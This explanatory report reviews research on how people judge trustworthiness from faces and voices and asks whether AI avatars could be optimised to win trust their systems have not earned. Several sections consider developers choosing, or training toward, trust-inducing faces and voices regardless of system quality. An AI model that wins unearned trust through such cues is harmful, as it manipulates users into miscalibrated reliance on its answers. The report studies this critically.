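# Can AI avatars be optimised to win trust they have not earned?

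## What is a trust cue, and when is it uninformative?

Some AI systems address their users through an avatar, which can be a face, a body, a voice, or a combination of these. Companies already use avatars for job interviews and customer service. The avatar is part of the system's persona, along with the manner and character the system presents. People almost immediately form an impression of how trustworthy a face looks, and psychologists have studied these impressions for about a century. A person's face and character at least belong to the same body, but a designer can choose an AI system's face and voice separately from the software that produces its answers, so an avatar might win trust that the system behind it has not earned.

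If a language model gives the same answer to the same question through two faces, and users rate one face as more trustworthy, the difference in ratings must come from the face.

Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this case in *Skin-Deep Bias*. In their study, 215 people each had an online job interview of about three minutes with one of four photorealistic avatars. All four avatars used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, with the same instructions and voice settings. On a seven-point scale of cognitive trust (roughly, how reliable the interviewer seemed), participants gave the Black avatars an average of 5.64 and the white avatars 5.28. The gap is small, and with only two faces in each group, it may reflect those particular faces as much as race. The interviewer also adapted its replies to each applicant, so the wording varied. Yang, Guo and Mousas got a similar result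 in virtual reality, according to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*. Their participants rated an agent modelled on a professor they knew as more knowledgeable and trustworthy than a generic agent with identical knowledge, though the voice changed along with the face. Such effects do not appear in every setting. *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues, 2026) suggests that time pressure and conflicting instructions can overshadow an agent's appearance.

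### Being trustworthy, seeming so, and relying

The word "trust" covers several different things in this literature. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. A system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which it meets a user's standards for a particular task. Nobody can observe this directly, and it can differ between users of the same system. In the paper's hypothetical example, a skin-cancer classifier is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. If a user with light skin and a user with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, the classifier meets that standard only for the user with light skin.

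Perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of all this, which researchers usually collect as ratings. Trust goes beyond that estimate. Schlicker and colleagues, following organisational psychology, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Researchers mostly study trust by asking people about it, so their evidence is mostly self-report. Reliance is acting on the system's output.

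Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. A user who trusts a system may still do the job by hand when a mistake would be serious. Another may follow a system they don't trust because they are short of time or, as Singh and Mayer point out, have no viable alternative. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from human-factors research against using observed dependence on a system as a measure of its trustworthiness. Users need calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system more where it is right more often, and neither high ratings nor heavy use shows that they have it.

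An experiment on charitable giving provides weak evidence of the gap between ratings and behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a real-money donation decision after advice from a language model, advice from another person, or no advice. They preferred the model's advice, yet donations did not differ across the three groups. The evidence is weak because, where advisers suggested an amount, the model's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, and both kinds of adviser tended to resemble the person they were advising. Advice close to what someone would have done anyway cannot change their decision much, however much they like the adviser.

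### The lens model

The lens model is the standard account of how people estimate character from a face. It is usually named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, although *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits his colleague Fritz Heider with introducing the idea. It gives the example of weather forecasting. A forecaster cannot observe tomorrow's weather, but can observe today's temperature and rainfall. Each of these cues is an imperfect indicator, and they act as a lens through which the forecaster views tomorrow's weather.

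In the model, the hidden quantity produces cues, some of which track it closely and some hardly at all. Brunswik's followers call the strength of this link "ecological validity". This report calls it cue validity, meaning the correlation between a cue (or an impression based on it) and actual trustworthy or reliable behaviour. A judge combines the cues into a verdict, giving more weight to some than to others, and this weighting is called cue utilisation. Accuracy is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.

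Kenneth Hammond applied this to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Because he had also measured these cues, he could examine separately which ones correlated with IQ and which ones the clinicians relied on.

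Accuracy needs both links. An equation that Tucker and others worked out in 1964 makes this exact. Without a further term for whatever a weighted sum of the cues fails to capture, it reads:

*accuracy = G × R_e × R_s*

*R_e* is how well the best weighted combination of the cues predicts the hidden quantity. *R_s* is how well a weighted combination of the same cues predicts the judge's verdicts, which depends on how consistently the judge uses them. *G* is how closely the two combinations agree. If the cues are unrelated to the hidden quantity, *R_e* is zero, so the product is zero however consistent or practised the judge is.

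The personality psychologist David Funder identified four conditions for this process to produce an accurate judgment of someone's character. In his Realistic Accuracy Model, which *Accurate Personality Judgment* summarises, information must be relevant and available to the judge, and the judge must detect it and use it correctly. A W. W. Norton textbook concludes that accurate judgment is difficult because the process can fail at any of the four.

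Schlicker and colleagues apply the conditions to AI. Information about how a system performs on the user's task is relevant. The quality of the training data may be relevant too, but users often have no access to it. If a developer publishes it behind a faint hyperlink, it is available, but hardly anyone detects it. People who find good information may still use it badly. For example, lay users seem to give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing.

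An avatar's face is available from the first second, users can hardly fail to detect it, and they use it to judge whether to trust the system. But it is not a relevant cue, because it doesn't indicate how trustworthy the system is. Schlicker and colleagues make this point about human-likeness in general, which promotes trust even though a developer could give a human-like form to any system, whatever its capabilities.

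### Agreement without accuracy

A trust cue is any feature that raises perceived trustworthiness, such as a smile or a pitch contour, whether or not it has any validity as a sign of actual trustworthiness. It is uninformative when its validity is zero, or close to it, in the setting where someone uses it.

Agreement between judges can make an uninformative cue look more informative than it is. This agreement is called consensus, and it concerns only the judges' side of the lens. Suppose all the judges in a large group agree on their ratings of four faces, and we later count how many promises out of ten each of the four people keeps.

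| Face | Smiling? | Every judge's rating (1 to 7) | Promises kept (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | 2 |
| B | yes | 5 | 8 |
| C | no | 3 | 8 |
| D | no | 2 | 2 |

Consensus is perfect. The correlation between the ratings and the promises kept is exactly zero, and so is the correlation for the smile. A judge who trusts the two smiling faces and turns away the others is right about B and D and wrong about A and C, which is what a coin would manage. All the judges make the same two mistakes, so recruiting a thousand more and averaging their ratings would not help. If A and B had kept two promises each and C and D eight, every judge would have been wrong about every face, still in full agreement. (That case would be less hopeless, oddly enough. Anyone who learned that the ratings ran backwards could reverse them.)

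Raters agree only partly about who looks trustworthy. Researchers estimate their agreement by splitting the variation in ratings into a part that comes from the thing rated and a part that comes from the rater. In *Consensus and (lack of) accuracy in perceptions of avatar trustworthiness* (Machneva, Evans and Stavrova, 2021), students rated cartoon avatars that other people had made to represent themselves. Differences between avatars accounted for 26% of the variance and differences between raters for 12%. The ratings bore no detectable relation to how the avatars' makers behaved. For human faces, *Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2014) says psychologists established early in the twentieth century that people agree in their impressions, but argues that the literature has greatly overstated how well those impressions indicate what a person is like.

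An experimenter can also make a cue uninformative by design. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) told participants that an AI manager would pick the best player in an online game. The pick was actually random, so the manager's face carried no information about its skill or fairness. Participants still rated managers with feminine-looking faces as more competent and trustworthy than those with masculine-looking faces, mainly when the decision went in the participant's favour. In a parallel experiment that described the manager only in text, the manager's gender made no reliable difference.

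A cue's validity depends on the setting. If only systems that had passed an outside test could use a certain voice, that voice would become informative. An avatar's appearance may also have some validity in practice. A firm that pays for a polished face may also pay for better engineering, so polish could be a faint sign of quality for a while. But that link lasts only as long as careless firms can't afford the same polish.

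### Costly signals and cheap cues

Costly-signalling models from economics and biology explain this last point. In these models, a signal stays reliable when it is easier to produce for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. Even a modest difficulty can be enough if it falls mostly on impostors, whereas a signal that is equally hard for everyone can't tell the two groups apart. Machneva and colleagues apply this reasoning to avatar-making software, where a trustworthy person and a cheat can produce a trustworthy-looking face with the same ease, so the face is what economists call cheap talk. Machneva and colleagues advise users to look at reviews and ratings from earlier interactions instead. A long record of good dealings is hard to build without dealing well, though people do forge reviews.

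Before testing the idea, Machneva and colleagues give reasons why an avatar might reveal something true about its maker. Most people dislike outright deception, and they tend to start from their own looks and character when they make an avatar. Earlier studies had also found that strangers could judge some broad traits, such as extraversion, from avatars somewhat better than chance. This argument transfers poorly to AI because it assumes that the avatar depicts its maker, and an AI system does not base its face on its own character. Lau and colleagues picked their four interviewers from a commercial avatar library and connected each to the same model, but they could have connected the same faces to a much worse one.

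### How a trust game works

To quantify validity, researchers need a measure of trustworthiness that does not come from ratings. Many use the trust game, also called the investment game. An investor receives tokens and can send all, some or none of them to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, typically by three or four, and the partner decides how much to give back. The two cannot talk. The amount the investor risks measures trust, and the amount the partner returns measures trustworthiness.

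Machneva and colleagues used a simplified version. In the first stage, people recruited online decided how many points out of 50 they would return if a stranger trusted them, and then each built an avatar. In the second stage, 315 students each saw 60 avatars from a pool of 360 and decided, for each one, whether to hand 25 points to its creator. The creators had chosen to return 34.6 points on average, so students gained on average by trusting them, and they did so 57% of the time. More than half of the creators returned everything and about a fifth returned nothing, so avatars that reflected this difference would have helped the students decide whom to trust.

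When the partner is a machine, the game tends to measure only the player's trust, not whether the partner deserves it. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, Barrow and Moore (2025) had 32 people play with a robot head that had eight different faces projected onto it. Participants rated the round-eyed faces as more trustworthy than the narrow-eyed ones and sent them more tokens. They never learned what the robot returned, so they had no behaviour to compare their trust with.

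The game also measures a particular kind of trustworthiness. Psychologists commonly divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and a partner who keeps the money fails on the last two. Someone who asks an AI system about a drug dose is mostly worried about whether the answer is right, which is a matter of ability. Trust game results may carry over to that situation, but showing that they do requires separate evidence.

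An AI avatar's trust cues could become uninformative by design or by accident. A developer might be able to find the face and voice that seem most trustworthy and attach them to a system of any quality. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, ask how to protect users from deceptive attempts to earn their trust, and this would be one. But a company might also arrive at the same cues without intending to, if it trains its avatars to be the ones users choose or rate highly and users like faces and voices that seem trustworthy.

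## How fast do people judge trustworthiness from faces and voices, and how much do they agree?

People judge trustworthiness from faces and voices very quickly. Average judgements hardly differ between large groups, but two individuals agree much less. Psychologists have studied this mostly with photographs of strangers and more recently with recorded voices. The speed matters because users see an avatar's face before the system has answered any questions. If a company trains its avatars on users' choices, it will settle on one trustworthy-looking face only if users broadly agree about which faces look trustworthy.

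### How long people need to look

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Participants judged unfamiliar faces after seeing them for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Judgments made after 100 milliseconds already correlated highly with judgments made with no time limit. Longer exposures did not significantly raise the correlation for any trait.

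These experiments compare judgments made after a brief look at a face with judgments made without a time limit. They show how little people need to see to reach the same judgment, but they don't test whether that judgment is right. Participants could also answer after the face had disappeared, so they may have thought for longer than they saw it.

Later work produced different figures, partly because it used different criteria. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* summarises an experiment in which exposures ranged from 17 milliseconds to unlimited viewing. Judgments of trustworthiness were better than chance after 33 milliseconds, though that is a weak criterion. Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Face evaluation*, estimate that people need about 150 to 200 milliseconds to make judgments that almost perfectly match unhurried ones. Judgments of age and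 sex, which people can actually read from a face, need only about 50 milliseconds.

The earliest impressions also seem cruder. Another experiment joined the top half of a trustworthy-looking face to the bottom half of an untrustworthy-looking one, or the reverse. Participants could not tell the two kinds of composite apart when they saw them for less than 100 milliseconds, but with more time they preferred the ones with the trustworthy top half.

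All these participants judged the faces because an experimenter told them to. Todorov and colleagues describe a study by Verosky and colleagues in which participants had no reason to evaluate the faces, because their task was to watch a cross in the middle of the screen and detect changes in its colour. Meanwhile, a face appeared every 167 milliseconds, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the participants' brain activity. Some of the faces stood out by looking either more or less trustworthy than the rest.

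Images shown at a fixed rate produce a voltage rhythm at the same rate. If the odd faces also recur at regular intervals, and the brain distinguishes them from the others, the recording will contain a second rhythm at the rate of the odd faces. Verosky and colleagues found consistent responses to the odd faces across much of the scalp. In a later study, changing the task instructions made no difference to this kind of response.

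That is good evidence that people register something about these faces without being asked to, but it may not be trustworthiness. Untrustworthy-looking faces tend to look slightly angry, and a brain that picked up only the difference in expression would produce the same rhythm. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* also points out that "automatic" can mean several things. Face impressions are fast and spontaneous, but researchers have not yet established whether forming them takes mental capacity. Watching a cross for colour changes is easy, whereas someone struggling with a tax form while an avatar talks to them may have less attention to spare for its face.

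### Children, infants and invented objects

According to Todorov and colleagues, seven-month-old infants appear to respond to differences in how trustworthy faces look, but not in how dominant they look, and children of three or four make judgments similar to those of adults.

*Development of face-based trustworthiness impressions in childhood* (Siddique, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reviews ten studies with 1,325 children and 851 adults and describes a slower development. Preschoolers can pick out trustworthy-looking faces, but they distinguish them from other faces less sharply than adults do, and they tend to be more trusting overall. In the five studies with enough data to calculate it, the gap between children and adults was 0.94 standard deviations at ages three to five, 0.85 at six to nine and 0.63 at ten to thirteen.

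Siddique and colleagues conclude that impressions become adult-like in the oldest group of children, because the gap between that group and adults is not statistically significant. This reading is generous. The gap of 0.63 isn't small, its p-value was 0.05, and the group contained only 137 children, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The studies also conflict. In a trust game, children aged five to eight already favoured happy faces over angry ones much as adults do, but in a storybook task, even eleven- and twelve-year-olds did not prefer a happy partner for jobs that required someone trustworthy.

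People can learn to form fast impressions of trustworthiness, so the speed of these impressions is not evidence that people are born with them, though their early start might suggest it. In *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, participants learned to regard some Greebles (computer-generated objects that psychologists invented for experiments) as more trustworthy than others. They then saw each Greeble for 100 milliseconds before visual noise covered it. Their ratings followed the training, both for familiar Greebles and for ones they had never seen. Users could presumably learn to trust a new style of avatar in the same way if their early experiences with it were good.

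### Agreement between averages

Todorov and colleagues collected trustworthiness ratings of the same faces from two different samples of people, more than ten years apart, and the average ratings correlated at 0.88. They also reanalysed a large study in which people in 11 world regions rated one set of faces. The average ratings from any two regions correlated at between 0.71 and 0.96, so if people in one region find a face trustworthy on average, people in another probably will too.

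These crowds seem to agree about something broader than trustworthiness. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) took ratings of emotionally neutral faces on many traits and applied principal components analysis, which summarises many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. They needed only two scores, valence (how good or bad a face seems overall) and dominance. Trustworthiness ratings are nearly interchangeable with valence. Across the 11 regions, they had a median correlation of 0.92 with a valence score that Todorov and colleagues calculated from 12 other judgments. People who rate a stranger's trustworthiness from the face alone are mostly reporting whether the stranger looks like someone to approach or avoid.

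Judgments of trustworthiness depend a lot on expression, even in faces that have no obvious expression. Todorov's group used statistics to identify the features that separated trustworthy-looking neutral faces from untrustworthy-looking ones. When they exaggerated those features, the trustworthy-looking faces began to look happy and the untrustworthy-looking ones angry. In a follow-up described in *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults*, participants sorted the exaggerated faces into six basic emotions, and only "angry", "happy" and "neutral" were chosen more often than chance.

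The usual explanation is overgeneralisation. A real smile helps people predict what someone is likely to do in the next few moments. Some people's lips turn up slightly at rest, and observers respond as if they were smiling faintly, then treat this apparent momentary mood as a lasting trait. Experiments on adaptation fit this account. After people have looked at angry faces for a while, a neutral face seems more trustworthy to them, and after happy faces it seems less so, as one would expect if judgments of emotion and trustworthiness share some perceptual processing. Designers choose an avatar's resting face, so they can choose one that resembles a faint smile.

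### Impressions from one "hello"

Judgements of voices follow much the same pattern. In *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage about a telephone conversation in a neutral tone, then extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 390 milliseconds. They played the clips online to 320 people, each of whom rated the voices on only one of ten traits, so that rating a voice's warmth could not influence the same listener's rating of its trustworthiness.

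The average ratings again varied mainly along two dimensions, valence and dominance, which together accounted for about 88% of the variation for both men's and women's voices. Trustworthiness, likeability and warmth sat close together on the valence dimension. For male voices, trustworthiness and likeability correlated at 0.93, so they were nearly the same rating. Women's voices tended to score higher on valence when their pitch rose through the word, and men's when their average pitch was higher. Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017), in *The sound of trustworthiness*, later found that the most trusted male "hello" started at a high pitch, dipped in the middle and ended on a strong rise.

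Voice assistants say much more than "hello", so it matters whether people judge a speaker similarly from one word and from longer speech. *Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content* (Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer, 2018) reports that listeners' judgments of speakers from one word correlated with their judgments of the same speakers from a sentence.

McAleer and colleagues also report high agreement among listeners, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 for trustworthiness, where the maximum is 1. Todorov and colleagues explain that alpha is best read as the expected correlation between the average ratings of two samples of the same size. Twenty-eight listeners rated trustworthiness, so another 28 would probably produce almost the same averages. Individual listeners could still disagree a great deal about the same voice.

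### Agreement between individuals

To measure how much individuals disagree, researchers have each judge rate every face at least twice, then divide the variation in the ratings by source, a method called variance partitioning. Suppose Ana rates face A 6 and face B 4 on a seven-point scale, while Ben rates them 4 and 2. Both find A more trustworthy by the same margin, so they differ only in leniency. Cara rates A 2 and B 6. She is not especially lenient or harsh, but she ranks the faces in the opposite order. Researchers attribute this kind of variation to the pairing of judge and face.

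We need the second round of ratings to distinguish Cara's stable preferences from noise. If she again prefers B by a wide margin, her preference is stable. If she now rates them equally, at least some of the first difference was noise.

Todorov and colleagues report that features of the faces account for less than 10% of the meaningful variance in trustworthiness judgments, which is the variance left after removing noise. The rest is idiosyncratic variance, which comes from differences between judges and from how individual judges respond to particular faces. It was larger than the shared variance both in a standardised set of neutral photographs and in a much more varied set from everyday settings. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found that most of the variance in simpler judgments, such as masculinity,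 is shared.

Average ratings can correlate at 0.88 across a decade even when faces explain less than a tenth of the meaningful variance. A made-up example shows how. Suppose the ratings of any two judges correlate at only 0.10 across a set of faces. (Leniency doesn't affect this correlation, because adding two points to all of Ana's ratings would not change how they correlate with Ben's.) If one judge's ratings have a variance of 1, then 0.10 of it is common to all the judges, and the other 0.90 is that judge's own taste plus noise.

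Now average the ratings of 100 judges. The common part stays at 0.10, because it is the same in all of them. The remainder shrinks to 0.90/100, or 0.009, because one judge's quirks are unrelated to another's and mostly cancel out. The common part therefore makes up 0.10/0.109 of the variance in the averages, which is about 0.92. For *n* judges whose ratings correlate at *r*, the general formula is:

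*reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If individual judges barely agree, with their ratings correlating at only 0.10, the average ratings from two separate panels of 100 judges would still correlate at about 0.92 (100 × 0.10 / (1 + 99 × 0.10)).

Such an average would predict any one user's ratings poorly. In the example, a single judge's ratings would correlate with the panel's average at about 0.30, so the average would explain roughly 9% of the variation in that judge's ratings. Working backwards with the same formula, an alpha of 0.93 from 28 listeners implies that the ratings of two typical listeners in the "hello" experiment correlated at about 0.32. They agreed much more than the judges in the made-up example, but much less than a reader might assume from an alpha of 0.93.

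*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024) measured how much ratings depended on the face or voice itself, and how much on individual raters' responses to particular faces or voices. In the first experiment, German speakers rated either 84 recordings of "Guten Morgen" or 84 photographs. The two sources contributed similar amounts to the variation in trustworthiness ratings, for both voices and faces. In the second experiment, British participants either heard the sound or watched the silent picture from short video clips of minor Canadian and Australian celebrities. The speech in these clips was more natural and varied, and listeners' individual responses to particular voices contributed more to perceived trustworthiness than the voices themselves did. Voice ratings were noisier than face ratings on most traits, but not on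 trustworthiness in the second experiment.

Lavan and Sutherland's shared part looks larger than the figure of less than 10% would suggest, partly because Todorov and colleagues count a judge's general leniency as idiosyncratic. Lavan and Sutherland count as idiosyncratic only how a judge responds to particular faces or voices, because a judge who gives everyone a 7 may trust everyone or may just prefer the top of the scale. The two groups also used different faces and voices.

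These choices affect the results enough that no single percentage will hold everywhere. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov found that the shared part grows when judges answer yes or no instead of using a scale. Many decisions about an AI system, such as whether to follow its advice, are closer to yes or no, so agreement might be somewhat higher there than the ratings suggest. The shared part was also larger for the cartoon avatars that Machneva and colleagues studied, perhaps because cartoons, like AI avatars, can vary in appearance much more than a set of neutral photographs does.

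Leniency gives a company no reason to prefer one face to another, because lenient users will tend to trust whichever avatar it picks and harsh users will tend to distrust it. Pairings do affect the choice, because they reflect each user's taste in particular faces. A company that gives every user the same face can exploit only the part of the impression that users share, and the popular face is the wrong choice for a user like Cara. A company that could learn each user's taste could exploit more, provided those tastes are stable.

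Differences between people's trustworthiness judgments seem to be stable, but nobody knows much about where they come from. Twin studies attribute them mainly to each person's own experiences and much less to genes. Todorov and colleagues suggest that some may come from resemblance to people the judge already knows. That would fit the virtual-reality study in which students put more trust in an agent modelled on a professor they knew. Todorov and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the differences may be impossible to explain.

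### Trustworthy for what?

In most of these experiments, participants judge how trustworthy a face or voice is without being told what they would be trusting the person with. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* criticises research on first impressions more generally for making participants respond to restricted, isolated stimuli and for lacking models that apply readily to everyday life.

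Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* describes research in which Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov supplied some of the missing context. In three experiments without that context, they used people's ratings to generate a picture of each person's idea of a trustworthy face. This is an example of the modelling methods that make faces adjustable. One participant's picture showed a middle-aged, smiling white woman with big eyes, and another's showed an older, rather stoic-looking Asian woman.

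A fourth experiment asked participants whom they would trust with a particular job, which was babysitting, car repairs or looking after their savings. The researchers generated faces from these choices and showed them to a new group. People tended to agree within a task, often picking the same face as the most trustworthy mechanic, for example. The preferred face changed between tasks, and the task influenced how trustworthy a face seemed more than anything else did.

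Some of the disagreement in the earlier studies may therefore come from judges who had different jobs in mind. If Ana was picturing a babysitter and Cara a financial adviser, they could rate the same two faces in opposite orders without having different tastes. A company whose AI system does only one job might find that its users agree more about the right face than the general ratings imply. But a general-purpose assistant may help with a sick child, a noisy gearbox and a pension, usually with the same face.

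## Do these impressions predict how a person or an AI will behave?

People who look trustworthy seem to behave slightly better than people who don't, but the difference is too small to be much use. An AI system's avatar has no such link to the system's behaviour, unless the way companies choose avatars happens to create one.

Researchers measure the accuracy of these impressions in two ways, so *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo and colleagues, 2022) pooled the research on faces in two meta-analyses. The first compared faces and gave a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. The second compared judges' performance with chance and gave an effect size of 0.27.

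A correlation of 0.14 means that impressions account for about 2% of the variation in actual trustworthiness (0.14 squared is 0.0196). It is easier to picture as a choice between two strangers. If looks and behaviour jointly follow a normal distribution, the probability that the better-rated of the two is also the more trustworthy is:

*0.5 + arcsin(r) / π*

For r = 0.14 this is about 54.5%. Someone who made 200 such choices would be right about 109 times, compared with about 100 times by flipping a coin.

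The 0.27 figure doesn't belong in this formula. Effect sizes for tests against chance usually depend on both how far and how consistently judges beat chance. If every judge were right 51% of the time, their accuracy would be very consistent but almost useless. Judges were more accurate about aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than about honesty, criminality or whether someone would return money. Foo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy is "unlikely to be of practical utility", and they note that most of the studies come from Western countries.

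### Paying people to judge well

People might judge faces better if mistakes cost them money. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) tested this with trust games in Zurich, in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* They photographed 31 people who had played as the partner, then had 131 students play as investors, who saw one of these faces in each round. An investor could keep all 12 Swiss francs or send 10 to the partner. The experimenters tripled the money sent, and the partner had already decided how much of the 30 francs to give back.

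Of these investors, 56 saw the original photographs and the other 75 saw altered versions. The 56 sent money more often to people they rated as trustworthy, but they were no better than chance at picking the people who returned more. Their decisions over the 31 rounds were worth an average of 257 francs, compared with 260 for deciding by coin toss. Never trusting anyone would have been worth 310, because the partners returned less than 7 francs on average.

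Investors might send money for reasons other than expecting it back, such as feeling that it is rude to distrust a stranger. So in a second experiment, 266 students only predicted how much each partner returned, and they earned more for better predictions. Their predictions were unrelated to the actual amounts, even when the photographs included hair and earrings.

Jaeger and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data on investors' decisions were about 34 times more likely under a model with no effect than under a model with one. The investors' ratings of the faces showed one statistically significant sign of accuracy, but it was tiny and did not reappear in the second experiment.

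These results probably justify less confidence than the Bayes factors suggest. A correlation across 31 faces has a margin of error of about 0.35 in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish a true correlation of 0.14 from zero. Recruiting more judges would not solve this, because the problem is that there were too few faces to judge.

Rick Wilson and Catherine Eckel ran a similar test in *Attributions of Trust and Trustworthiness* (2024). They showed participants photographs of people from earlier trust games and paid them for correctly guessing how those people had played. The participants guessed with little accuracy, and their errors were systematic. McCaig (2023), in *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?*, reports that stereotypes about gender, skin colour and attractiveness influenced the guesses.

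### Fraud, war crimes and cheating

Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, looked at more serious forms of untrustworthiness than keeping a stranger's money in a laboratory game. An earlier study had found that people rated America's Most Wanted criminals as less trustworthy than Nobel Peace Prize winners and other honoured people. Rule and colleagues suspected that the type of photograph explained the difference in ratings.

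One study compared 38 Peace Prize winners with 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested. Raters who saw the celebrities' mug shots gave them 3.13 on a seven-point scale and the laureates 4.23. When media portraits of the same celebrities replaced the mug shots, the celebrities scored 4.02 and the laureates 3.96, so the raters' apparent accuracy came from the mug shots.

Rule and colleagues then used ordinary portraits throughout. Fifteen executives convicted of fraud scored 3.85, and 15 executives of the same rank and industry scored 3.97. Twenty-five soldiers convicted of war crimes scored 4.01, and 25 holders of the Purple Heart scored 4.12. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant. The comparison groups are also imperfect. Some of the other executives may have committed fraud without being caught, and the Purple Heart is awarded for being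 wounded or killed in action, so it isn't evidence of good character.

The cheating experiment measured behaviour more cleanly. Forty-six students had five minutes to answer exam questions, with a $100 prize for the best score. An experimenter secretly watched through a one-way mirror and saw 26 of them cheat by working after the bell. Fifty students at another university rated their photographs for trustworthiness, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with cheating. The same raters' judgements of extraversion correlated at 0.30 with the photographed students' descriptions of themselves, so the photographs did carry some information. With 46 students, though, the experiment is too small to rule out a correlation of 0.14 either.

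We can use these raters to estimate how well one person would judge trustworthiness alone, as most people do when they meet an avatar. Their trustworthiness ratings correlated with one another at about 0.20. A single rating would therefore correlate at about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20) with the impression the raters share, and the average of all 50 would correlate with it at about 0.96. Suppose the average correlates with behaviour at 0.14, as in the meta-analysis, and each rater's departures from the shared impression are unrelated to behaviour. One rater's correlation with behaviour would be 0.14 × 0.45 / 0.96, or about 0.065. That person would pick the more trustworthy of two strangers about 52% of the time.

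### The case for some accuracy

Several earlier studies of economic games found that people could detect trustworthy partners about 55% of the time, which is close to what a correlation of 0.14 implies. Jaeger and colleagues are sceptical of these results because many of the studies used the same set of photographs, and some deliberately selected the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately. The findings are also inconsistent about when people are accurate. One study found accuracy only for men, in photographs that included hair, and another found it only in cropped photographs, more so for women.

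*Internalized Impressions* (Slepian and Ames, 2016) reports the most interesting positive result. In a game played by 90 MBA students, each player drew a card marked "high" or "low", chose whether to tell the truth about it, and then spent two or three minutes trying to persuade a partner to believe the claim. Players who were believed earned 10 points if they had told the truth and 20 if they had lied. Players who were not believed earned nothing, and a partner who believed a liar lost 20.

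Each student played ten partners, which gave Slepian and Ames 900 decisions to analyse. Two days earlier they had photographed the students with neutral expressions, and strangers had rated the photographs online. The ratings correlated at 0.22 with how often the students told the truth. The correlation remained when Slepian and Ames accounted for how well the players already knew each other.

They attribute this to how other people treat someone over a lifetime. Strangers smile at people with trustworthy-looking faces and believe them, and these people come to expect this treatment and try to live up to it. The students' predictions fit this account. Those with more trustworthy-looking faces expected their partners to trust them more often, and those who expected trust intended to be honest more often. Their intentions predicted what they did.

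This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. Genes that influence both face and character could produce some of the same pattern, and Slepian and Ames acknowledge that a better test would change people's expectations and see whether their honesty changes. The students also stated their intentions just before playing, which may have encouraged them to act as they had said they would. The main result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

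Other researchers have tested whether facial measurements predict behaviour, especially the ratio of a face's width to its height. *The shape of a leader's face* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study covering six decades, in which leaders with proportionally wider faces were slightly more likely to start military action. But *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the ratio does not differ between men and women, which casts doubt on the theory that a wide face is a sign of male aggression and dominance. Even if the finding about leaders is correct, it concerns aggression, and an aggressive leader may still be honest.

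### Algorithms that read faces

Some researchers argue that software can find information in faces that people miss. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) collected photographs and personality questionnaires from 12,447 volunteers. They trained neural networks to predict scores for the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the photographs. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36.

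Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, applied an updated version to photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The scores predicted the rank of their business schools, their pay and their career progress. In the paper's 2025 draft, men in the top fifth for "desirable" personality earned 8.4% more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. The gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7% after the researchers controlled for race, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as smiling. The pay figures are estimates from a data company's model.

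This may be an advance in predicting careers, but it doesn't show that trustworthiness is visible in a face. None of the Big Five traits directly measures honesty. Employers also see applicants' faces, so software that predicts pay from a photograph could be picking up employers' preferences. People choose their own profile pictures, and a conscientious person may take more trouble over theirs, so the software may be learning from the choice of picture as well as from the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises Kachur and colleagues for a related inference, from the accuracy of their predictions to the claim that personality is related to facial structure.

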